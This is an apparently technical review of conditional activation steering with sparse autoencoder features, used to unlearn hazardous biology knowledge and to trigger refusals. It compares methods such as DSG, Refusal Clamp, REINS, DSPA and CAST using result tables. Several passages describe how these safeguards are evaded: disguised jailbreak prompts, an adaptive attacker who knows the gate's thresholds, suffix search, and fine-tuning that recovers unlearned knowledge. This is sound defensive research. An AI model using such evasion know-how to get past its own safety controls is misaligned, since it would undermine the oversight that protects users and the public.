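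Muhamed and colleagues tested thresholds from the 60th to the 97th percentile and recommend the 90th to the 95th. With lower thresholds, the clamp interfered more with general knowledge, while higher ones let more WMDP questions pass without triggering it. They also report that a good threshold can partly make up for a looser choice of features.

The gate itself adds almost no running time. On a 1,024-token input, the self-gated clamp increased running time by 3.1% and DSG increased it by 3.6%, a difference smaller than the variation between runs.

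The trigger features and τ are calibrated on one version of the model, so the rule may stop working if a provider lets customers fine-tune that model. Muhamed and colleagues fine-tuned on the WMDP biology test itself for ten epochs. The activations kept nearly the same directions and lengths, yet accuracy under DSG slowly recovered. When DSG was also active during fine-tuning, accuracy stayed near guessing for about six epochs and then rose. These accuracy results don't show whether the trigger stopped firing or the model learned to answer despite the clamp.

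### A harder test, where forget and retain texts are alike

Bioweapons papers are easy to tell apart from Wikipedia, but the forget and retain texts in MUSE, an unlearning benchmark, are harder to distinguish. In News, both are BBC articles. In Books, the model must forget the Harry Potter novels but keep the contents of a Harry Potter fan wiki. Muhamed and colleagues first fine-tuned gemma-2-2b-it on each collection, then applied DSG with 20 features and a clamp of −500. They set the threshold at the 95th percentile for Books and the 90th for News, because the lower threshold removed more memorised text from News.

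| | News, before | News, with DSG | Books, before | Books, with DSG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word-for-word recall of forget texts | 21.15 | 11.80 | 15.80 | 8.73 |
| Knowledge of forget texts | 29.51 | 0.44 | 33.90 | 1.79 |
| Knowledge of retain texts | 26.78 | 25.65 | 35.28 | 37.10 |
| Privacy leakage (target −5 to 5) | −88.16 | 12.08 | −98.80 | −23.18 |

The model lost nearly all its knowledge of the forget texts, and its performance on the retain texts fell only slightly, but it could still reproduce a good part of the forget texts word for word. On News, RMU reduced word-for-word recall further than DSG, to 9.60, but left the model with most of its knowledge of the forget texts.

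Privacy leakage measures whether an attacker can tell that a text was in the training data. A strongly negative score means the model still shows signs of having trained on the text, and a strongly positive one means the unlearning went too far. DSG scored below the target range on one part and above it on the other. Gradient ascent, which trains the model to predict the forget texts badly, was the only method to reach the range. It did so on Books, where it also destroyed 98% of the model's knowledge of the retain texts. A clamp seems poorly suited to this goal. The weights still hold the memorised text, so an input below τ reveals it, while an input above τ triggers an edit so large that the model's odd behaviour could itself be a clue.

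The News result is puzzling because a trigger that detects topics should fire about equally often on both sets if they come from the same pool of articles. The selection step may have found features for particular people and events in the forget articles, which would make the rule closer to a list of names than to a topic detector. Such a rule would suit requests to unlearn specific documents, but the News result would then be weak evidence that a trigger can detect an unfamiliar dangerous question.

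Muhamed and colleagues also tested DSG on four unlearning requests in sequence. One version kept every feature selected for any request, up to 80 in all. A larger trigger set fires on more harmless tokens, but recomputing the percentile raises τ to compensate, and performance stayed stable over the four requests. A fixed threshold would probably have become less selective with each request.

### Rare harmful prompts

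A threshold at the 95th percentile lets 5% of harmless calibration texts trigger the clamp. Whether that is acceptable depends on how common harmful prompts are. Suppose 1 prompt in 1,000 is harmful, and the rule fires on 95% of harmful prompts and 5% of harmless ones. Among 100,000 prompts, it would fire on 95 of the 100 harmful prompts and 4,995 of the 99,900 harmless ones, so about 98% of the clamps would be on harmless prompts.

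With the 1% false-trigger rate estimated from MMLU, about 91% of clamps still fall on harmless prompts. For half the clamps to fall on harmful prompts, the false-trigger rate would have to be roughly 0.1%. That requires a threshold at the 99.9th percentile, well outside the range Muhamed and colleagues tried. This percentile is hard to estimate because even 10,000 calibration texts leave only ten above it. A higher threshold also misses more harmful prompts.

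The method may still be usable when a high share of its clamps fire on harmless prompts, if each one does little harm, such as making an answer about finches slightly worse. But DSG's clamp is strong enough to push the model close to guessing on biology questions it had answered reliably. If the 5% of harmless prompts that trigger it are mostly about biology, students and doctors are harmed most, and an average over all users won't show this.

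### Rules that act while the model writes

DSG's published algorithm computes ρ on an input sequence and does not specify whether to update ρ as the model generates text. This matters for jailbreaks, prompts that hide a harmful request in harmless-looking wording, because the danger may appear only in the reply. *Graph-Regularized Sparse Autoencoders for LLM Safety Steering* (Yeon, Cinus and colleagues, 2025) uses one gate before generation and another during it. Its SAEs are trained at four layers of Llama-3-8B, with an added penalty that favours similar decoder weights for entries of h that tend to be active together. Unlike ordinary SAE training, this training also uses labels for harmful and harmless prompts.

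The input gate averages h over the prompt's tokens at each of the four layers and encodes the averages with the SAEs. A random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, turns the result into a risk score between 0 and 1. At 0.65 or above, the system returns a stock refusal. Below 0.30, the model answers normally. Between those thresholds, the continuation gate scores each generated token with the same classifier. Steering switches on after two consecutive tokens score above 0.9 and switches off after three consecutive tokens score below 0.7. With scores of 0.95, 0.50, 0.92 and 0.93, steering starts at the fourth token, because the first high score was not followed by another.

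Requiring a feature to fire on two consecutive tokens prevents many of the false alarms that accumulate over long texts. If false alarms occur independently on 0.1% of tokens, a 500-token text has about a 0.05% chance of containing two in a row, compared with a 39% chance of containing at least one. The reduction would be smaller if false alarms cluster. The continuation gate never runs on prompts that score below 0.30, so it would miss a well-disguised jailbreak, which would score in that range.

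Both gates use a classifier that takes every SAE feature as input, 65,536 per layer and about 262,000 over four layers for the prompt. There is no short list of trigger features for a person to inspect, so the method loses most of the readability that motivates feature triggers. The system then shifts h along a weighted mix of about 5,200 decoder directions instead of clamping it.

Yeon and colleagues tested the gates on JailbreakBench, which contains both harmful and harmless requests. They measured general ability partly with GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

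| | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 2.6% | 10.8% | 79.4% |
| Steering every token, no gate | 73.1% | 11.4% | 65.7% |
| Input gate only | 78.3% | 8.4% | 72.6% |
| Both gates | 84.6% | 5.7% | 74.7% |

Each gate reduced unnecessary refusals and restored part of the lost mathematics score. Each also increased refusals of harmful prompts, which a gate that only withholds steering could not easily do. The stock refusal is a likely reason, since it works without steering. Mathematics accuracy with both gates was still 4.7 points below the unsteered model's, so the gates evidently allowed some steering on harmless problems.

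With an SAE trained without the graph penalty and everything else unchanged, the model refused 67.8% of harmful prompts and 9.0% of harmless ones. Yeon and colleagues attribute the gap between the two SAEs to better steering directions. But the gates use the same SAE that supplies those directions, so better detection may explain part of the gap.

On held-out prompts, the classifier scored a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one 99.1% of the time, compared with 96.2% on partial replies. The training data contained equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples, so the scores overstate the chance of harm when harmful prompts are rarer. If a score of 0.65 means a 65% chance of harm in an even mix, a prompt with that score has only about a 0.2% chance of being harmful when 1 prompt in 1,000 is. The system would still refuse it outright. An attacker who knows the gate's thresholds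 and the steering directions can do much better than one who does not. Under that attack, refusal of harmful prompts fell to 51.9%.

### From single tokens to the course of a reply

A gate that runs during generation also has to choose which tokens to edit once steering seems warranted. *Right Token, Right Time* (Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues, 2026) limits edits to a fixed share of tokens, such as 20%, and compares rules for choosing them. All the rules add the same vector with the same strength, so they differ only in which tokens they edit.

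Their simpler rule, Contrastive Feature Projection (CFP), edits the tokens whose activations are least aligned with the desired behavior. It finds the ten SAE features whose average activation rises most from neutral text to text that shows the target behavior, and adds their decoder directions into one fixed vector. While the model runs, CFP takes the dot product of each token's activation h with this vector, reversing the sign if the aim is to suppress the behavior, and steers when the result is below a threshold.

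Eshraghi and colleagues describe CFP as a budgeted form of feature-triggered steering, but its gate is a dense condition that doesn't require any feature to fire. The SAE only helps to build the vector. This matters because a dot product with a feature's decoder direction can be large even when the feature's activation is zero. In the toy example from the start of the report, feature 2 was inactive on the token (3, 1), yet the dot product of (3, 1) with the feature's decoder direction (0.6, 0.8) is 2.6. The dot product also includes anything else in h that overlaps with the vector, which the encoder's threshold would have filtered out.

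CFP judges every token alone. It cannot distinguish a brief dip in a reply that is otherwise on target from a reply that is drifting away. The other rule, Closed-Loop Adaptive Bernoulli Steering (CLABS), adds a memory. It converts the dot product to a standard score s_t, measures the shortfall e_t from a target level s*, and keeps a running average m_t of recent shortfalls:

e_t = s* − s_t

m_t = 0.8 m_{t−1} + 0.2 e_t

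P(steer token t) = p_0 + 1.0 e_t + 0.2 m_t, cut off at 0 and 1

The constant p_0 sets the budget, and the average m_t covers roughly the last five tokens. If a shortfall of 0.5 appears after a stretch with none, m_t is 0.1 and the probability is p_0 + 0.52. If the same shortfall has lasted many tokens, m_t approaches 0.5 and the probability approaches p_0 + 0.60. With these settings, the current token therefore affects the probability much more than the history of the reply does.

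Steering changes the later activations that the gate depends on, so the rule forms a feedback loop that could oscillate. Eshraghi and colleagues prove that the loop settles for a stated range of settings, if steering shifts alignment linearly. They also calibrate each gate with steering switched on, because a threshold fitted to unsteered text would steer less than the budget allows.

The rules were tested on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, with steering meant to reduce toxicity or to induce fear or sadness. At the smallest budgets, CFP and CLABS changed the text two to three times as much as random timing or rules based on the model's uncertainty. On the emotion targets, CLABS steered about half the tokens and achieved 89% to 92% of the effect of steering all of them. For toxicity steering on Gemma, perplexity, which rises as text becomes less fluent, was 23.0 without steering and 41.2 with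 steering on every token. At a 50% budget, it was 30.2 for random timing, 24.5 for CFP and 23.9 for CLABS.

Choosing the tokens by their activations made a large difference, and adding memory made a small one. The perplexities of CFP and CLABS differ by less than their spread between runs, and CLABS did better mainly at small budgets. Neither rule determines whether a prompt needs steering, because a budget gate is tuned to use its full budget whatever the subject. Harmless requests would therefore be edited too unless a prompt-level gate came first.

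Timing rules can also work without an SAE. *GAPS* (Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues, 2026) adds a gate on individual entries of h to an existing token-level gate. For each entry, it fits one bell curve to activations on toxic text and another to activations on non-toxic text. It edits an entry only if the entry reliably separates the two kinds of text and its value at the current generation step is more likely under the toxic curve. With Gemma-3 4B, 6.52% of the unsteered model's continuations were toxic. A token-level gate that scales the edit by a trained probe's output reduced this to 3.52%, and adding the entry-level checks reduced it to 0.48% under the same limit on lost capability. Adding the checks to the conditional steering method from *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* reduced its toxicity rate from 3.70% to 2.14%. Fereidouni and colleagues attribute most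 of the gain to the check that runs at every step.

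## Choosing what to clamp when the trigger fires

The designer must choose which features to change once a trigger fires, at which layer, in which direction and by how much. Most of the unlearning systems described so far clamp the same features that triggered the rule, because the search that found those features already linked them to the topic. Farrell and colleagues clamp each feature where it fires, and DSG clamps its whole set of features on every token. A designer can also clamp a feature unrelated to the topic, such as one linked to refusal, and use the trigger features only to detect the topic.

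The size of the edit depends on how many features are clamped. If each decoder direction has length one, clamping one silent feature to −500 moves h by 500. Clamping 20 such features to −500 moves it by about 500 × √20, or 2,236, if their directions are roughly perpendicular.

The effect depends on how large this is relative to h. Suppose h has length 150 and is perpendicular to the target's direction. After a clamp to −500, the vector has length 522, and the length of the original h is only 29% of that. Two such tokens whose activations had a cosine similarity of 0 would now have one of 0.92. Later layers rescale their input to a standard length before using it, so they would receive nearly the same vector for both tokens. A clamp to +500 would do the same damage. The sign matters mainly when the edit is small enough that later layers can still use the rest of h. In that case, a positive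 value adds the concept and a negative value pushes away from it.

### A refusal feature as the target

Khoriaty and colleagues compared the two kinds of target on gemma-2-2b, a pretrained model with no training as an assistant, reading and editing activations at layer 7. They chose triggers by counting, as Farrell and colleagues did, but with harmless biology as the retain set and a stricter cutoff. For example, they used 0.0001, or one token in 10,000, which is 100 times stricter than the 1% in Farrell and colleagues' example.

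The Clamp Prime method clamps the trigger features themselves. Its best version sets five features to −300 wherever they fire. Refusal Clamp, the system from the opening example, uses ten trigger features and sets a target feature labelled as refusal to −500.

To rank the methods, they combined the two test scores into one number, which they call alignment. It starts from retention, the share of the model's above-chance accuracy that survives the edit:

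R = min(1, max(ε, accuracy after − 0.25) / max(ε, accuracy before − 0.25))

alignment = R on MMLU × (1 − R on WMDP biology)

Here ε is a small positive constant. A model scores 1 if it forgets all the hazardous knowledge and nothing else, and close to 0 if it forgets everything, because its retention on MMLU is then close to 0. The table gives the best result for each method, with the score recomputed from the accuracies.

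| | WMDP biology accuracy | MMLU accuracy | Alignment, as published | Alignment, recomputed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 0.5860 | 0.5710 | 0 | 0 |
| RMU (fine-tuning) | 0.3150 | 0.5834 | 0.8065 | 0.8065 |
| Clamp Prime | 0.2985 | 0.5517 | 0.7964 | 0.8042 |
| Refusal Clamp | 0.2718 | 0.5352 | 0.8226 | 0.8308 |

The published MMLU retention scores for the two clamps don't match their accuracies. For Refusal Clamp, retention should be (0.5352 − 0.25) / (0.5710 − 0.25) = 0.888, but the published value is 0.880. For Clamp Prime, it should be 0.940, but the published value is 0.931. Both published values fit an unmodified-model accuracy of about 0.574, so the team may have divided by the score from a different baseline run. The error lowers the scores of the team's own methods and doesn't change the ranking.

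The evidence for ranking Refusal Clamp above RMU is weak. Its lead is only 0.016 as published, or 0.024 as recomputed, while RMU's accuracy on the 1,273 WMDP biology questions has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points, or about 0.04 on the alignment scale. Each method's score is also its best over several settings. In addition, RMU learned what to preserve from Wikipedia text, while the clamps used harmless biology text. Khoriaty and colleagues acknowledge that this probably inflates the clamps' scores slightly on subjects close to biology, such as human aging.

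They also claim better retention than Farrell and colleagues' clamp, but the results table doesn't include that clamp. The closest one in the table is Clamp Prime.

### Refusal or general damage

The name Refusal Clamp suggests that the model recognises a dangerous question and declines to answer. Several facts count against that reading.

The model was not trained to refuse. Its SAE may still contain a feature for text in which someone refuses, since such text is common on the web, but the feature's label came from a language model's summary of examples and may be wrong. Even if the label is right, clamping the feature to −500 pushes h away from refusal, probably far enough to outweigh everything else in the vector.

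The model's output is the most direct evidence of a clamp's effect. Khoriaty and colleagues attacked the clamped model with an automated search for a suffix that would make it answer one WMDP question. The search got the unmodified model to produce text on the subject, while the clamped model and the RMU model "continued to output gibberish". Gibberish keeps the hazardous answer from the user, but unlike a refusal, it isn't readable. The team notes that one question and a short search can't establish robustness, and that anyone with the model's weights can remove the clamp.

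Accuracy scores can't settle what to clamp. This kind of multiple-choice test compares the probabilities the model gives to the four options, so a refusal and a breakdown look the same. Suppose the model guesses whenever a trigger fires and otherwise answers as before. Retention is then the share of questions on which no trigger fires, and alignment is the hit rate on dangerous questions multiplied by the share of harmless questions left alone. Neither score depends on which feature is clamped, so any edit strong enough to reduce the model to guessing would score the same.

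Under that assumption, Refusal Clamp fired on about 94% of the dangerous questions and 11% of the harmless ones, while Clamp Prime fired on about 86% and 6%. Refusal Clamp's larger MMLU loss could therefore come from its longer trigger list. It uses Clamp Prime's five features, whose labels cover coronavirus, viral RNA, viral infections, disease transmission and respiratory illness. It adds five more, labeled for viral infections, disease statistics, mental health during the pandemic, safety rules in public spaces, and cybersecurity threats. The MMLU questions include 223 on human aging and 100 on computer science, where some of the added features could easily fire.

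None of the ten feature labels mentions weapons, even though the team used harmless biology to filter out general features. Most describe public health, so a nurse asking about pandemic statistics would probably trigger the clamp. But the researchers published the whole intervention as a ten-row table, so a reader can see this problem and spot the cybersecurity feature without running the model.

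If clamping a random feature to −500 on the same triggers gave the same scores, the result would not depend on the target being a refusal feature. Farrell and colleagues ran this random-feature control on their own clamp and got different results in two models, but Khoriaty and colleagues report no such control. The comparison with Clamp Prime can't replace it, because the number of triggers and the clamp value change along with the target. On present evidence, general damage on triggered tokens explains the results better than refusal does.

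### How often a feature is exactly zero

Khoriaty and colleagues raised the firing threshold above zero because, they write, features are rarely exactly zero. They report that at most 19% of the features at layer 7 ever reached zero in the whole dataset. This can't be true of a working SAE's activations, because if 81% of 16,000 features were never zero, about 13,000 would be active on every token. The SAE that Muhamed and colleagues used for DSG, also with 16,000 features and for an instruction-tuned version of the same model, had about 142 active per token, so an average feature was zero on more than 99% of tokens.

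The same passage also describes features as rarely "exactly non-zero", which is the opposite claim and close to what sparsity implies. The sentence may contain a mistake, or the team may have counted the encoder's scores, which are almost never exactly zero, before the function σ sets most of them to zero.

The 0.05 threshold probably made little difference. The SAE comes from Gemma Scope, Google's collection for the Gemma 2 models, which uses JumpReLU, so any nonzero activation is above the feature's own threshold θ_j. If θ_j is at least 0.05, every nonzero activation is also above 0.05. The published settings for the best Clamp Prime model specify the action that compares each activation with zero instead of a raised threshold. Its method is therefore the self-gated clamp of Farrell and colleagues with a different retain set.

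### Why harm might trigger and refusal might be the target

Other work gives better support than this experiment for triggering on harm features and clamping refusal features. In *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) studied instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, which do refuse harmful requests. For each of seven categories of harm, they identified features that influence refusal. Seven features in Gemma and ten in Llama appeared in every category. They treat these as refusal features, and the features found in only some categories as harm features.

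Suppressing harm features lowered the activation of refusal features at the end of the prompt by 48% in Gemma and 51% in Llama. Suppressing a random set of features 100 times larger lowered it by 5% and 19%. The probability that the reply would open with "I", as refusals usually do, dropped by 0.71 in Gemma and 0.37 in Llama, compared with 0.06 and 0.04 for the random set. The random set's effect in Llama is not negligible, but the results in both models clearly indicate that harm features increase refusal.

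The sorting rule is cruder than the causal test because a feature that appears for every category of harm might represent danger in general rather than refusal. Yeo and colleagues describe the shared features as relating to concepts such as compliance and approval, which supports their view that these features represent refusal, but they acknowledge that some of the features they found are hard to interpret.

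If the reading is right, a conditional clamp can turn on the refusal features when the harm features fail to do so. That helps only if the harm features still fire in those cases. Yeo and colleagues have evidence on this from harmful requests reworded to look innocent. They restated the requests plainly, kept those where the model refused the plain version, and compared feature activations between the two wordings.

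| | Fall in refusal features, disguised against plain | Fall in harm features |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, complied with disguised request | 73% | 49% |
| Gemma, refused disguised request | 18% | 30% |
| Llama, complied with disguised request | 40% | 10% |
| Llama, refused disguised request | 10% | 5% |

In Llama, the harm features barely weakened on the requests that got through, so a trigger on them would probably still have fired. In Gemma, the harm features lost 49% of their activation, but most of that loss was on the chat-format tokens that separate the user's turn from the reply. A trigger that uses only the words of the request might therefore hold up better than the 49% suggests. These figures are averages, though, and how often a trigger fires depends on how many individual prompts stay above its threshold.

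Where refusal features fire also matters for the edit. Yeo and colleagues found that they peak on the closing chat tokens, while harm features tend to fire on the words that carry the harm. A token-level rule that clamps refusal wherever a trigger fires would therefore clamp it on a word like "virus" in the middle of the prompt. A better rule would record that a trigger fired and raise the refusal feature on the closing tokens or at the start of the reply. The pretrained model in Khoriaty and colleagues' experiment had no learned chat format, so it had no such place to raise the feature.

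### Raising a refusal feature

A refusal feature can make a model refuse more often when its steering coefficient is positive and moderate in size. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on Alibaba's instruction-tuned Qwen3 models and tested one refusal feature each in Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B. They ran each model on a single example of a harmful request followed by a refusal, kept the features active on at least five tokens of the reply, and picked the most effective one. They used a dense refusal direction to help choose the layer, and excluded the last fifth of the layers because a direction there may affect only the words of a refusal. They chose layer 18 of 28 in Qwen3-1.7B and layer 19 in Qwen3-4B.

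The edit has no trigger and adds α v_j to h on every token except the first. The table gives the percentage of prompts refused before and after steering. XSTest and WildGuard contain safe and unsafe prompts, and the mixed set combines ordinary instructions with harmful ones from four sources.

| Model and test | Safe prompts, before | Safe prompts, after | Unsafe prompts, before | Unsafe prompts, after |
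|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, XSTest | 4.4 | 9.6 | 59.5 | 76.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, WildGuard | 4.3 | 18.3 | 26.3 | 40.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, mixed set | 0.9 | 10.6 | 41.7 | 66.7 |
| Qwen3-4B, XSTest | 3.2 | 51.6 | 68.5 | 95.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, WildGuard | 4.4 | 30.7 | 40.5 | 54.9 |
| Qwen3-4B, mixed set | 0.8 | 28.5 | 76.0 | 93.0 |

In all three tests on Qwen3-4B, the refusal rate rose by more percentage points on safe prompts than on unsafe ones. So the feature makes the model refuse in general, and something else has to determine when to clamp it. O'Brien and colleagues found the same problem with Phi-3 Mini.

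A gate would considerably change the balance between refusing unsafe prompts and refusing safe ones. Suppose a trigger fired on 90% of the unsafe XSTest prompts and 5% of the safe ones, regardless of how the model would have answered. Qwen3-4B would then refuse about 92% of the unsafe prompts and 6% of the safe ones. XSTest is a hard test for a trigger because its safe prompts deliberately use dangerous-sounding words, and a trigger is most likely to misfire on such prompts.

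The edit was useful only within a narrow range of sizes. Refusals of unsafe prompts rose with α, peaked at roughly 0.3 to 0.5, and fell to nearly zero at larger values, which He and colleagues attribute to excessive disruption of the model's activations. Steering along a random feature also nearly eliminated refusals, which fell in Qwen3-4B from 76.0% to 1.2% on the harmful prompts in the mixed set. The values of α can't be compared directly with a clamp of −500, since SAEs differ in scale, but a larger edit clearly doesn't always produce more refusals.

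The refusal rates are somewhat uncertain because He and colleagues counted a reply as a refusal if it contained any of twelve phrases, such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". A reply that apologizes and then answers would count as a refusal, and so would an endless string of apologies. Nonsense without any of the phrases would count as compliance, so the near-zero refusal rates at large α don't mean that the model gave harmful answers.

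### Counting refusals apart from breakdowns

*REINS* separates these outcomes by sorting each reply to a harmful prompt into harmful answers, explicit refusals, other safe replies and collapsed output, meaning text that is empty, repetitive or incoherent. The researchers tested Qwen3.5-4B-Base, also a pretrained model, on prompts that hide a harmful request inside a plausible task. They had revised those prompts until this model usually answered them, so the rate of harmful answers without steering is high by design.

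The method edits two sets of features. For each harmful prompt, it lets the unsteered model begin a hidden reply, finds the 12 features that contribute most to it, and zeroes them during the real reply. It also raises two refusal features on the first eight tokens. To choose these two, the researchers averaged each feature's activation over example refusals and subtracted its average over neutral answers or over the model's own replies to harmful prompts, whichever was larger. They add 5.5 times this difference, so the size of the edit depends on how active the feature normally is during a refusal.

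| | Harmful answers | Explicit refusals | Other safe replies | Collapsed output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 90.3% | 3.7% | 5.7% | 0.3% |
| 14 random features zeroed | 90.4% | 3.3% | 5.3% | 1.0% |
| 40 selected features clamped to −1 | 65.0% | 2.3% | 13.7% | 19.0% |
| CorrSteer-A | 43.7% | 23.7% | 12.3% | 20.3% |
| *REINS*, no gate | 26.3% | 63.7% | 7.3% | 2.7% |
| *REINS*, with gate | 26.7% | 62.7% | 8.3% | 2.3% |

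So a pretrained model can learn to refuse through SAE features alone, in readable sentences, about 64% of the time. This weakens the objection to Refusal Clamp that a pretrained model has no refusal behavior to elicit, but strengthens the objections to the clamp's sign and size.

A count of harmful answers can mislead. In the row with 40 clamped features, harmful answers fell by 25 points, but explicit refusals also fell, and collapsed output rose by nearly 19 points. The researchers present this row as an adaptation of O'Brien and colleagues' method, but it is a poor test of that method because it suppresses features that distinguish harmful from harmless prompts, whereas O'Brien and colleagues amplified a refusal feature. CorrSteer-A adds features whose activity correlates with refusals in a calibration set. On AdvBench, another set of harmful prompts, it reduced harmful answers to 0% because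 all its outputs collapsed.

The researchers also tested each half of the method alone. Zeroing the harm features reduced harmful answers, but the model often gave other safe replies instead of refusing. Raising the refusal features produced more refusals but left many harmful answers in place. The two sets of features hardly overlap, with no shared features among 7,200 selections in the 4B model and three in the 2B model. This agrees with the separation that Yeo and colleagues found, but it is partly a result of the selection formula, which penalizes refusal-related features when selecting for harm and vice versa.

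Results were weaker on other models. In Qwen3.5-2B-Base, explicit refusals reached 43.9%, and 12.8% of outputs collapsed. In the instruction-tuned Gemma-3-1B-IT, refusals rose from 3.0% to only 21.3%.

Without a gate, the edit also made the 4B model refuse 22.3% of matched safe prompts, which keep the setting of a harmful prompt but ask for something legitimate, up from 3.7% without steering. The gated version turns steering on or off once per prompt. It averages each SAE feature's activation over the prompt's tokens and compares the result with a pattern of the 256 feature averages that differ most between harmful and harmless calibration prompts. If the cosine similarity reaches a threshold, steering switches on. This happened for 99.3% of the harmful prompts and 4.3% of the matched safe ones, and refusals of the safe prompts fell to 4.7%.

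Those gate figures may overstate how well the gate detects harm. In the published examples, the harmful prompts are mostly long requests that set up a role or a project, and the safe counterparts are mostly short questions, so a gate could separate many of them by form alone. With 256 entries, the pattern is also much harder to inspect than a list of ten triggers.

### Reading in one layer and editing in another

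Most of the systems above place the trigger and the edit at the same layer, which forces a compromise because the layer where a feature best identifies a topic may not be the layer where an edit best controls the reply. In *REINS*, zeroing features in early layers risked damaging the model's output broadly, while zeroing only those in very late layers had too weak an effect. *REINS* therefore zeroes features only at layer 14 and above in a 32-layer model.

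*DSPA* (Wedgwood, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) uses one SAE in an early or middle layer to read the prompt and another in a late layer to supply the features to edit. The goal is preference alignment, which means making replies more like those that people prefer. The method uses a dataset that pairs each prompt with a chosen and a rejected response.

The link between the layers is a table A, computed once in advance without training. For each prompt x and each early feature i, let ρ_i(x) be the share of prompt tokens on which the feature fires. A gate g_i(x) equals 1 if ρ_i(x) is at or above a chosen percentile of that feature's values over all prompts, and 0 otherwise. For each late feature j, let Δ_j be the share of tokens on which it fires in the chosen response minus its share in the rejected one. Then

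A_ij = average over all pairs of g_i(x) × Δ_j

A strongly negative A_ij means that when prompts activate feature i, late feature j is more common in the replies that people rejected.

For a new prompt, DSPA takes the early features with the highest ρ_i(x), adds up their rows of A, and picks the late features with the lowest totals. During the reply, it reduces each of these on any token where it is already active:

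f_j becomes max(f_j − α M_t, 0)

Here M_t is the largest activation of any late feature on that token, so the size of the edit scales with the model's own activations.

Suppose late feature j tracks padding phrases, and early feature i, which tracks programming, has its gate open on 10 of 100 prompts. On those 10, feature j fires on 2% of tokens in chosen responses and 12% in rejected ones, so A_ij is 10 × (−0.10) / 100 = −0.01. When a new programming question opens the gate, DSPA would probably select feature j for reduction. If feature j has activation 3 on some token, M_t is 20 and α is 0.1, its activation falls to 1. DSPA makes no edit on tokens where feature j is inactive.

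This arrangement also avoids the problem in the opening toy example, where an edit changed the reading of the trigger feature. An edit at a late layer can't alter activations at an earlier layer on the same token, so the trigger feature has the same value with or without the edit. The edit still affects later readings by changing the words the model writes, but this doesn't affect DSPA, which reads only the prompt.

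The table may be less specific to the prompt than its description suggests. If an early feature is silent on a larger share of prompts than the chosen percentile, its cutoff is zero. By the definition above, its gate then counts as open on every prompt, and its row of A records only the general difference between chosen and rejected responses. Most SAE features are silent on most text, so this could affect many rows. Ranking a new prompt's features by ρ_i(x) also favours features that fire on almost any text. Both effects would make DSPA choose similar targets for different prompts.

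The results still favour it over a fixed set of SAE features. The table gives scores on MT-Bench, where a language model grades answers, and AlpacaEval, where a language model compares them with reference answers. DPO, in the last row, fine-tunes the model's weights on the preference data.

| | Gemma-2-2B, MT-Bench | Gemma-2-2B, AlpacaEval | Gemma-2-9B, MT-Bench | Gemma-2-9B, AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
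| Unsteered | 3.91 | 17.54 | 4.39 | 21.12 |
| Fixed set of SAE features | 3.49 | 9.33 | 4.33 | 13.56 |
| Dense direction | 4.32 | 16.94 | 4.36 | 18.88 |
| DSPA | 4.39 | 19.30 | 5.02 | 20.00 |
| DPO | 4.36 | 15.82 | 5.05 | 17.39 |

The fixed set did worse than no steering in every column, and DSPA beat the unsteered model in three of four. On Qwen3-8B, DPO was well ahead, scoring 5.52 on MT-Bench against 4.86 for DSPA. No method changed accuracy on multiple-choice tests much. Wedgwood and colleagues caution that small differences may be noise and that they tuned DPO only lightly. They also found that most of the features DSPA edits concern style and text organisation, and automated judges can be sensitive to style.

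In the main experiments, DSPA only reduces features that are already active. Using the same layout for refusal would require an early trigger to raise the late refusal feature, which may be near zero on a disguised harmful request. The new value would have to be large enough to produce a refusal but small enough that the model can still write one, a problem He and colleagues also ran into.

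## Feature triggers and dense directions as detectors

*Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (Lee, Padhi et al., 2024) introduced Conditional Activation Steering (CAST), which uses a dense direction instead of SAE features to decide when to steer. CAST adds a refusal vector to h only when the prompt passes a test against a second vector, the condition vector.

### How CAST decides

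To make a condition vector for harmfulness, Lee and colleagues had a language model write 4,050 harmful prompts, 90 for each of the 45 categories in the Sorry-Bench test. They paired each with a random instruction from Alpaca, a public set of everyday requests. At each layer, they averaged h over the tokens of each prompt, subtracted the overall mean, and took the first principal component, the direction along which the averages vary most, as that layer's condition vector c.

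At run time, CAST projects h onto c and computes the cosine similarity between h and its projection:

proj_c h = ((c·h) / (c·c)) c

score(h) = cos(h, proj_c h) = |c·h| / (|c| |h|)

Because of the absolute value, the score doesn't depend on whether the activation points toward c or away from it. With c = (1, 0), the vectors (3, 1) and (−3, 1) both score 0.95. Lee and colleagues apply tanh to the projection before the comparison, but tanh changes sign with its input, so h and −h still get the same score. Losing the sign does no harm if nearly all activations have projections onto c with the same sign.

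The condition holds when the score is above a threshold, or below it, depending on the model. A grid search tries different thresholds, both comparisons, and layers from the first half of the model, and keeps the combination with the highest F1 on the training prompts. It can also combine layers, so that the condition holds if any one of them passes. The selected condition was a score below 0.048 at layer 7 for Hermes 2 Pro and above 0.558 at layer 2 for Zephyr. CAST checks the condition once, on the prompt, and if it holds, adds the refusal vector throughout the reply.

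Lee and colleagues tested seven open chat models on 450 harmful prompts from Sorry-Bench and 500 harmless ones from Alpaca. The table gives the percentage refused.

| Model | Harmful, unsteered | Harmful, always steered | Harmful, CAST | Harmless, unsteered | Harmless, always steered | Harmless, CAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 1.8B | 45.8 | 100.0 | 90.7 | 0.0 | 96.4 | 2.2 |
| Danube 3 | 46.2 | 77.1 | 69.8 | 0.6 | 46.0 | 1.8 |
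| OLMo SFT | 53.1 | 93.3 | 86.2 | 5.2 | 89.6 | 6.0 |
| Zephyr | 35.8 | 99.3 | 88.2 | 0.2 | 94.8 | 6.8 |
| Hermes 2 Pro | 19.3 | 98.0 | 83.3 | 1.0 | 91.8 | 2.4 |
| Qwen 1.5 32B | 80.7 | 84.4 | 86.7 | 3.0 | 80.6 | 3.2 |
| NeuralDaredevil | 25.8 | 99.1 | 83.3 | 2.4 | 98.6 | 3.0 |

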